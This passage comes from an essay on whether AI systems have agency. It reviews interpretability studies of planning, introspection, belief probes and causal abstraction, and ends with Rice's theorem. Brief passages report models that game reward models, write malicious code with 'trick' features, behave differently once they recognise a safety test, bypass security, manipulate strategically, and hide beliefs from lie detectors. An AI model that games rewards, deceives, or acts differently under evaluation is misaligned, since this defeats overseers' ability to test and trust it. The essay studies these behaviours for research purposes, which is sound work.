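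The decoded maps usually mark the goal's true square, but they often mark neighbouring squares as the goal too, and they show walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, though, the probe's top prediction for the goal was on average less than two steps from the right square. This is evidence that the model represents its surroundings, but it is weaker than evidence from a linear probe, because a nonlinear probe can compute some of the map itself.

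The model's map can change how we should interpret its mistakes. Suppose the goal is directly above the model's position and the model moves left. If its map places the goal up and to the left, moving left is a sensible way to pursue it, even though the move looks like a failure to pursue the goal on the real grid.

Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and found that the model made one of them 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. That share ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% on grids with few walls. They conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from the lack of a goal.

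That conclusion is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the evidence for it. Often two of the four possible moves are good, so a mistaken move can be right on a faulty map by luck. The map also contains the probe's own errors. On the smallest grids, the published figures imply that about 8.6% of all moves were right on the real grid but wrong on the decoded map, while only 1.3% were right on the decoded map alone, so the real grid predicted the model's moves better. On the largest grids, both figures were about 13%. Arghal and colleagues got a closer fit by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes any move more likely to count as sensible.

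The researchers also tried to read the model's next ten moves from its activations. After the model had reasoned, but before it answered, the probe identified the next move 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. The 66% isn't surprising, since the model had just reasoned about which way to go. Longer plans were harder to decode. Before reasoning, the probe got the next five moves all correct 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do this about once in a thousand attempts, but it is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. The decoded map became less accurate after reasoning, falling from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the activations had shifted from representing the layout of the grid to representing the choice of a single move.

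These findings don't show that the map controls the model's actions. To test that, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the goal or the model, so that no move was best on both. They then ran the model on one grid while replacing its activations with those from the other. Replacing the activations at a single layer didn't change the move in any of 456 attempts, but replacing them at every layer always did. They think the relevant information is spread across the layers. They may be right, but replacing the activations at every layer is close to giving the model the other grid, so the result reveals little about the map in particular.

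The evidence about the goal is also limited. The probes show that the model represents G's location, but a model instructed to avoid G would need to represent it too.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Several teams have studied a type of network that learned the game from rewards alone. Its designers neither programmed it to plan nor gave it a model of how boxes move. Yet its success rate rose by 4.7% when it processed the opening position ten times before its first move, as if extra time to think helped.

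Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a trained network. They decided in advance that the network would count as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

Researchers trained linear probes on a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both depend on moves the network had not yet made. The main probes used only that square's activations and had 160 adjustable numbers, so they could hardly solve the puzzle themselves. They did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations.

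When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions mostly join up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from both ends as the network processes a position. In one case the arrows first traced an attractive but impossible route, then a longer one that worked. The predictions also became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the player wait five steps before moving.

To test whether the network acted on these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They altered the activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go. The table shows how often, in per cent, the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when the researchers added random patterns of similar size instead.

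| Layer altered | Player's route | Random pattern | Box's route | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns also made the network take the longer route fairly often, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network. Disturbance is least able to explain the result for boxes in the third layer. In the successful trials, the boxes still ended up on their targets, so the intervention had changed the plan but not the goal.

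Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to work out how a network of this type builds its plans. The network has 96 "channels", each of which holds one number for every square on the board. They found that 59 of these channels record routes, which let the researchers read the plan without a probe. For example, a high number in a "push right" channel means the player will push a box on that square to the right.

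Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues could also make the player take a different move 88.1% of the time by changing the channels that record the movements of the player and the boxes.

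The network builds the routes through its weights, some of which extend a route forward from a box and others backward from a target. Obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along any route that hits an obstacle and erase it. When there are two routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after the researchers made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle.

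They conclude that the network is the kind of learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues had described, and that its internal values differ slightly from its training reward. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, but the strength of a route's activations doesn't reflect its length. The network still tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

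There is strong evidence that the network searches, but it is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Taufeeque and colleagues found activations that mark where the targets are and others that work roughly like scores for possible moves. They did not find a separate part that represents the aim of getting boxes onto targets, and that aim may exist only in how the whole mechanism works.

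### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it often chooses the rhyme first, rather than improvising until the last word and then looking for one. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

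The researchers had broken the model's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to occur with something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and words in the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending. They also added features for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, changing the features had an effect only at the line break, where the model seems to make its plan.

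These experiments are evidence that a plan controls what the model does, at least for the length of a line. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. *What's the Plan?*, a 2026 paper, used simpler techniques on many models and reported that steering a model's activations could change its rhyme or its answer to a question.

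*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test. A model counts as planning only if the same internal representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For instance, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" rather than "a" before it. Some models pass the test in such simple cases. With couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Frontier models have improved a lot since Claude 3.5 Haiku, so these results are a poor guide to how far ahead current models can plan.

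### Whether a model can report its own states

The Anthropic researchers also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could not explain how it did simple arithmetic. When it added 36 and 59, some features estimated the sum at about 92, while others computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach but not the one it had used.

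Some accounts of free will, like Frankfurt's, require a free agent to have some attitude to its own desires, so the agent must represent some of its own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models have the simpler ability to notice a state that someone has planted in them. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

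Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20% of trials, at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported detecting anything. In the successful trials, it reported the concept before writing about it, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. Planting a concept didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

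Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on agency, because agents can often tell what they meant to do from what happened by accident. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, and the model's reply then described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also planted the pattern for "bread" in the activations from before that point, the reply described the word as intentional. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether the word fits the conversation. This means someone who tampers with a model can make it describe a word it never chose as intentional, much as the dean's brainwashers left Beth approving of values they had given her.

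Lindsey also found some evidence that models can control their internal states. When a model was told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, its activations came to resemble the pattern for aquariums. The resemblance was weaker, but still stronger than normal, when the model was told *not* to think about aquariums.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this detection works in models with public weights, mainly Gemma3-27B. By default, certain features lead the model to deny that it detects a planted concept. When a concept is planted, it activates other features that suppress these. Naming the concept depends largely on separate mechanisms in later layers.

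Training strongly affects what models report. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a concept about 42% of the time when none was present, about as often as when one was. In another model, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after a stage of training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations behind Gemma's refusals of requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though its false alarm rate also rose, from zero to 7.3%. A chatbot's denial that anything unusual is happening inside it is therefore weak evidence that nothing is.

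Some researchers doubt that these results amount to introspection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reviews two objections: interfering with a model's activations may simply push it towards saying yes, and models can't reliably distinguish such interference from a change to their input. Macar and colleagues have a good reply to the first. If one pattern worked by pushing the model towards "yes", the opposite pattern should not work. They took pairs of concepts the model detected well and subtracted each concept's pattern from the other's, which produced two opposite patterns. In 23.3% of the pairs, both patterns triggered detection.

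Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), accept that models can detect planted concepts and ask what this detection involves. The model may represent its own state as its own, or it may just detect and report an irregularity, as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without representing itself as an alarm. They cite work by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who found that models can often detect that something is wrong without being able to identify the planted concept, and that they then tend to guess common words.

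This more modest explanation fits the evidence well, including Macar and colleagues' finding that detecting a concept and naming it depend on different mechanisms. It could also account for the "bread" experiment, since a word that doesn't match the activations before it is an irregularity too. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not directly show that the model represents its own state.

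Training can improve such reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that learned to identify planted concepts it had not encountered during training. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel warn that training of this kind may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability.

### States that don't reach the output

A model may also have states that it could put into words but doesn't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents a method for finding them. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the method finds a pattern of activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at a time. When all of them are suppressed, the model still writes fluently but does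 poorly on more complex reasoning.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, starts with a comparison with the small part of brain activity that people can describe, control and reason with. The paper it summarizes takes no position on whether models have experiences.

Some of its results concern goals. In a model trained to cater to flaws in the systems that score its answers, the method found "reward" and "bias". In a model that tended to write malicious code, it found "secretly" and "trick". These words suggest what the models were doing but don't prove it, since "trick" might also be active in a model looking for tricks in someone else's code.

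Intervening on a model's internal patterns gives better evidence than observing them alone. During some safety tests, inspection turned up words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the situation as a test. Removing those patterns could make the model behave maliciously in ways it had not before. A behavioural test can therefore mislead if the system recognises it as a test, and inspection can help to expose this.

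In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations that nobody interrupted, and during those conversations patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honest" became active inside the model. When the researchers removed those patterns, which is close to removing a value, most of the improvement disappeared.

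Developers also inspect models for system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to the methods in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search for unusually strong features during training. The search found episodes of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security. In one case, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

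Researchers supplied the label, so it is open to Cappelen and Dever's objection about the dog's snout, and it doesn't show that the model felt guilty. The card's results on emotions are more relevant to control. According to the guide, positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation and increased destructive actions. If so, these internal states influence what the model does, whatever they should be called. But they are not goals, because making an agent careless doesn't give it something to aim at.

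### How the findings match List's conditions

Causal control is the most directly tested of List's three conditions. Researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features to test whether the line depended on the plan. They also planted a word in 25 poems, and a route in 200 Sokoban levels, to test whether a plan produces the matching action in other circumstances, and it usually did. A plan is a reasonable candidate for an intention, because it concerns something the system has yet to do and helps to bring it about. Causal control is still an open question for gpt-oss-20b, because Arghal and colleagues could read a map and a partial plan but could not isolate and change either one.

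For intentional agency, the evidence about beliefs is better than the evidence about desires. The Othello network's board and the Sokoban network's record of targets are at least candidates for beliefs. If someone altered the Sokoban network so that it represented a target in the wrong place, it would probably send boxes there, but only its record of where the target is would have changed. A test of its goal would leave that record alone and make the network push boxes off their targets. The Sokoban experiments changed only the network's routes, so they didn't test its goal. Removing the patterns for "ethical" and "honest" comes closer to such a test, though it is hard to say whether those patterns represent something the model was trying to achieve.

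Self-monitoring is not one of List's conditions, but the Tehran critics think that a free agent must be able to revise its ultimate goals. Noticing a planted word doesn't show that a system can do this. To test for goal revision, researchers would need to find a goal inside a system, give the system a good reason to abandon it, and check whether the goal itself changed or only what the system said about it.

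None of these studies set out to test alternative possibilities, but one of Taufeeque and colleagues' examples bears on them. They gave the Sokoban network a puzzle in which a box could take two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. The network represented both routes at first, and then one representation suppressed the other. List could say that the network had two options and took one. An incompatibilist could point out that the outcome was never open, because the network's weights slightly favour going down first, which breaks the tie.

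## Whether inspection can give a single answer

Researchers concluded that the Sokoban network searches for routes. Another equally careful team might conclude from the same weights that it does something else. Many combinations of goals and planners fit any behaviour, and people look inside a system partly to narrow them down. Inspection can do this only if careful inspectors of the same system reach the same account of it, or at least accounts that agree on whether it has a goal.

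Inspectors might agree about each system they had studied without having a method of inspection that works for every program. Whether anyone could write one down is a separate question. Even a method that produced a verdict on every program would settle little if an equally good method produced the opposite verdicts.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Anyone who claims that a network carries out an algorithm has to say which parts of the network correspond to which steps. One precise way to do this is causal abstraction, a mapping under which interventions on the network correspond to interventions on the simpler algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a puzzle that psychologists use to study children and animals. The player sees two pairs of shapes and answers yes if the shapes match in both pairs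 or in neither, and no if they match in only one. The answer is yes for two circles and two squares, and also for a circle with a star and a square with a diamond. It is no for two circles and a square with a diamond.

An obvious algorithm for the puzzle has three steps:

1. Check whether the first pair match.
2. Check whether the second pair match.
3. Answer yes if the two checks gave the same result.

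Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-made network for this task. Suppose there are only two shapes, which the network receives as 0 and 1. One unit subtracts the second shape from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and each outputs 0 if the result is negative. Both units are at 0 if the shapes match, while one is at 1 and the other at 0 if they differ. So "the first pair match" in the algorithm corresponds to "these two units are equal" in the network.

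An inspector can test this with activation patching. She gives the network two matching pairs, for which the answer is yes, and then overwrites the two units with the values they had when the first pair didn't match. In the algorithm, one check now gives "different" and the other "same", so the answer should change to no. If the network's answer matches the algorithm's for this and every other swap of this kind, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

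Trained networks are rarely organized this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network that had learned the puzzle, no group of neurons corresponded to either check. They found the algorithm only after rotating the activations, which means reading each check from a weighted sum of many neurons.

With a more elaborate mapping, an inspector can find things that arguably aren't there. In another example from the same paper, a circuit has two inner parts. One records whether the first pair of shapes match, and the other works out the final answer directly from all four shapes. Neither records whether the second pair match, but she can calculate this from the two parts, because the final answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. If she counts this calculation as part of her mapping, she can report that the circuit checks both pairs.

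To change the supposed second check, she has to set the final answer to whatever follows from the new second check and the unchanged first one, so she carries out step 3 herself. A colleague who disallows such mappings will report that the circuit makes only one check, even though both of them know everything about how it works.

### Any network and any algorithm

If there is no limit on mappings, this kind of disagreement can arise almost anywhere. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that meets five conditions:

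- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
- No two inputs produce exactly the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, there is some pattern of activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network already gives the right answers.

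Roughly speaking, the theorem holds because each input produces a unique pattern of activations. A complicated enough mapping can identify the input from this pattern and assign whatever value the algorithm would have computed at that step. When an inspector changes the value at a step, the mapping can supply activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The mapping works something like a lookup table, and it performs the computation that the inspector attributes to the network.

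The theorem applies only to networks that already give the right answers, so it doesn't imply that every network can play chess. But it is a problem for psychologism, Block's view that the internal process matters. Suppose a network had only memorised the moves of Shannon's searching program. If it met the five conditions, some mapping would match it perfectly to the searching algorithm. Someone who agrees with Block would need another reason to say that this network doesn't search.

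Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that can't do the task at all. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. The task resembled the one about John, Mary and the milk. In one sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first or second, and outputs the other name.

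The algorithm matched the models perfectly even before training, when their weights were still random. Sutter and colleagues could also match it to the two smallest models, which never learn the task, though less accurately once those models were fully trained. A perfect match therefore doesn't prove that a model carries out the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

Powerful mappings can also hide where a network does something. In a network trained on the shape puzzle, mappings limited to rotations worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, so the information about the pairs seems to be easiest to get at in the early layers. More complicated mappings matched almost perfectly in every layer and so didn't reveal this difference.

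### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without strange mappings, a network can have many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a great many for one network using quite simple mappings. They trained a network with two inner layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which means answering yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking for each of the two acceptable cases in turn.

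The network was small enough for the researchers to test every part separately. They found 85 parts that could do the whole job on their own. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would fit. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

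Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the 45,543 explanations are not all different algorithms. They left out trivial variants, such as those that only swap the labels 0 and 1. When they repeated the experiment with other small networks, none had only one interpretation of this kind. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

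The number fell when one network had to learn up to four logical functions at once. That might help people inspecting language models, which also do many things with the same weights, but the networks tested were tiny, so the comparison is weak. Méloux and colleagues agree that their results may not apply to large models, but say that someone would have to show why the problem goes away.

Many disagreements of this sort wouldn't matter to someone asking about agency. Two inspectors of the booking assistant might disagree about which neurons hold the fare and still agree that it compares fares to find the lowest. Their disagreement would be serious if one said that it compares fares and the other said that it recognises familiar routes and recalls the usual choice. The "exclusive or" experiment shows that two inspectors could describe different processes and both descriptions could pass the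 usual tests. It does not show that inspectors would disagree about goals, because none of the explanations of "exclusive or" includes a goal.

### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, on a simple account of what computing is, any physical object carries out any computation. A rock that cools overnight passes through a long series of physical states, and someone could label the first state as the first step of a chess program, the second as the second step, and so on until the game is over. Under those labels, the rock has gone through every step in the right order. If that were enough to run a program, a computer would run Shannon's program in no stronger sense than a rock does, and inspecting either one could not show which program it was running.

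David Chalmers replied that an object carries out a computation only if it would also have followed the program had the inputs been different. A chess program would have moved differently if its opponent had, but the labels describe only what the rock did. Chalmers also required the separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the object, and those parts to affect one another as the program specifies. This is a good answer to the argument about the rock, and activation patching tests for much the same conditions.

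Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because Chalmers's reply doesn't defeat it. The network responds to different inputs, and interventions on it have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The match is easy to achieve because researchers are free to choose which patterns of activations count as the algorithm's parts.

### What could justify a limit on mappings

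The usual remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. The proof no longer applies under that restriction, and trained networks begin to look different from random ones. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task with the names about 3,000 steps into training. The most complicated mapping that Sutter and colleagues tried gave a nearly perfect match before training and at every stage of it. Simpler mappings gave a perfect match only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model.

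Training made the algorithm easier to find, as one would expect if the model had learned to carry it out. An inspector can therefore learn more from how complicated a mapping has to be than from whether one exists.

A simple mapping is more likely than a complicated one to be faithful to the network, partly because the network has to use the information too. Its layers work largely by taking weighted sums, so a later layer can probably read whatever an inspector can read from a weighted sum. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it has known exceptions. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat a series of symbols. These networks record each symbol's place in the series by the size of a pattern, and no rotation would separate the symbols from their places, though the networks depend on both. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model,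 but nobody can rule one out in advance.

Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust rotations because the match they give improves as the model's performance does, but they admit they can't support this intuition with an argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even a simple mapping may add something that isn't in the model.

A better test is whether a mapping works in cases that weren't used to construct it. Sutter and colleagues fitted a complicated mapping to sentences with one set of names, and it matched poorly on sentences with other names. If it had captured how the model handles names, it should have worked on the new ones too. Geiger and colleagues make this kind of prediction central to good explanation. If a child solves the puzzle by comparing the members of each pair, she should also manage when the second pair are arrows pointing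 up or down, provided she can tell up from down. If she can't, her method for the shapes was narrower than the algorithm suggested.

Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, a network carries out an algorithm even if the only mapping between them is bizarre. They add that many true statements of this kind explain very little. So when two inspectors disagree, they should ask whose account better predicts what the system will do next.

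List could accept this, since he already looks to the best explanation for evidence of agency. People who think the internal process determines whether a system has agency would find it harder to accept, because they wanted a fact about the machine that doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to explain. They can reply that inspectors don't get to choose whether a mapping works on new names. That seems right, and it probably rules out most of the bizarre mappings, but it may leave more than one.

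*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three technical safeguards: assigning each part of a system to only one part of the simpler model, penalising mappings that ignore real causal influences, and changing several parts at once to detect interactions between them. It acknowledges that a sufficiently complicated mapping might still pass, and leaves to future work the question of which valid abstractions are also good explanations.

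### From information to belief

Inspectors who agree on a mapping can still disagree about what to call the thing they have found. Reading information from a network, such as the map of the maze in gpt-oss-20b, is easier than showing that the network uses it. Showing that the system believes something is harder still.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence was true. The probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on sentences containing "not", which the original set lacked. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about chance, even when the probes had trained on other sentences with "not". The probes had apparently found something that correlates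 with truth in simple sentences but not in others.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, went on to propose four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** The readings are mostly right on plain matters of fact that the model has had every chance to learn.
- **Coherence.** A sentence and its denial get opposite readings, rewording makes no difference, and the method also works on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
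- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on the state when it works out what to write.

They argue that accuracy alone is too weak a standard because researchers can only test it on settled questions. Nearly all settled truths are also things most Westerners believe and anyone can check online, so an accurate probe might be tracking either of those. Coherence alone is also too weak, since what most Westerners believe is fairly coherent. Another team's probe, built mainly on coherence, proved fragile in the same tests.

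A model's internal state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. Two inspectors could therefore agree on how well a state meets each requirement and still disagree about whether to call it a belief, just as people might disagree about whether a friend with inconsistent opinions really believes any of them. This disagreement is milder than the one about mappings, because both inspectors can report their findings and let others decide whether the state counts as a belief.

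Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. The study tested two kinds of probe and two other lie detectors. All four did better on more capable models when researchers simply prompted the models to lie. But the probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Only a detector that reads the model's written reasoning still did well, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. Even a reliable reading of beliefs would cover only half of agency, and an inspector would need comparable standards for goals.

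### Rice's theorem

Even if inspectors agreed about every system they examined, they might still be using a different idea for each one. A general method would be a procedure that always correctly determines whether a program is an agent, whatever the program.

Henry Rice published a theorem in 1953 that rules out many general methods of inspecting programs. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

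The proof relies on Turing's result that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Suppose someone claims to have a procedure that decides whether any given program behaves like a thrifty booking assistant. A program that never responds doesn't behave like one. Now take any program at all, and call it X. To find out whether X ever stops:

1. Write a new program that begins by running X and ignores the result.
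2. Have the new program then do exactly what the booking assistant does.
3. Ask the procedure whether the new program behaves like a thrifty booking assistant.

If X stops, the new program gives the same outputs as the assistant, so the answer is yes. If X runs forever, the new program never gets as far as booking a train, so the answer is no. The procedure would therefore reveal whether X stops. This would work for every X, which Turing showed to be impossible, so there is no such procedure. The same argument works for any other property of what programs compute. (If a program that never responds has the property, the new program should imitate one that lacks it.)

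The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is built. For example, a procedure can easily check whether a program's description has at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

Whether Rice's theorem applies to agency depends on what agency is. Shannon's two chess machines make the same move in every position, so someone who thinks that agency depends only on what a system computes must say that both are agents or that neither is. The theorem applies to agency in that sense. Someone who thinks that the searching program is an agent and the dictionary isn't must think that agency depends on more than what a system computes, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to that kind of property. If agency depends on a system's history or its living body, a procedure that reads only the program would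 fail regardless of the theorem.

Examining a system's internal process may not avoid undecidability. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) proves that no general method can decide certain properties of construction, such as having a given number of states and stopping on every input. The definition of an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues may face a similar problem. To apply it, an inspector has to find a part of the program that searches for high-scoring options. Whether a part does that depends on what it computes, so the same difficulty could arise when inspecting the parts.

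### The dispute over applying the theorem

Fox was responding to a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, which used Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Fox thinks this misapplies the theorem, because intelligence probably depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, its answers would have been just as good, but people would have thought it less intelligent. So two programs can compute the same thing but differ in intelligence, in which case Rice's theorem doesn't show that intelligence is undecidable. Fox regards the question as open until someone defines intelligence more precisely.

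The objection seems weaker for agency. A booking assistant that took a year to choose a train would be useless, but it might still be pursuing a cheap fare. Shannon's dictionary provides a better reason to doubt that Rice's theorem applies to agency.

Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's. On this account, a system's safety depends only on what it does, not on its source code, so no procedure can certify the safety of every such system over an unlimited range of inputs. The premise that only behavior matters is more plausible for safety than for agency, though Fox would dispute it even for safety. A program could write a secret into its memory and erase it before answering. Its output would be harmless, but anyone watching the memory could have read the secret.

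Majumdar (2026) argues similarly in *The Relativity of AGI* that no procedure can certify that a system is an AGI. Majumdar says that being an AGI depends only on a system's inputs and outputs, but the paper's definition also limits time, memory and computing power. A program full of pointless delays could exceed those limits while giving the same outputs as one that stayed within them. By Fox's reasoning, then, being an AGI under this definition does not depend only on what the system computes, so the argument needs more than Rice's theorem.

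Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves, and argues that no procedure can determine in general whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change. If agency is the kind of property that the theorem covers, an inspector might be right about a system's current weights but unable to say whether her verdict would still be true after the system modified itself.

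### One program at a time

Rice's theorem rules out a single method for judging all programs. As Fox stresses, this doesn't mean that any particular program is impossible to judge. No general method can tell whether every program stops, but it is easy to see that a program stops if all it does is print one word. Similarly, people can study a thermostat or Shannon's chess program and give good reasons for calling it an agent or not.

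A frozen language model should be easier to inspect than an arbitrary program in one respect. It does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it can't get stuck on one forever. It also accepts only a limited amount of text, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and in principle someone could try them all and record what the model does with each. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system is decidable in this sense, but warns that the work may be too great for anyone to do.

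With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible inputs of exactly 100 tokens, which is roughly a paragraph of text. An inspector can't check them one by one, so they have to find some regularity in the weights that covers a great many inputs at once, which again involves choosing a mapping.

Even the complete list would not satisfy someone who thinks the process matters, because it would be a lookup table like Block's and would not show how the model produced the responses.
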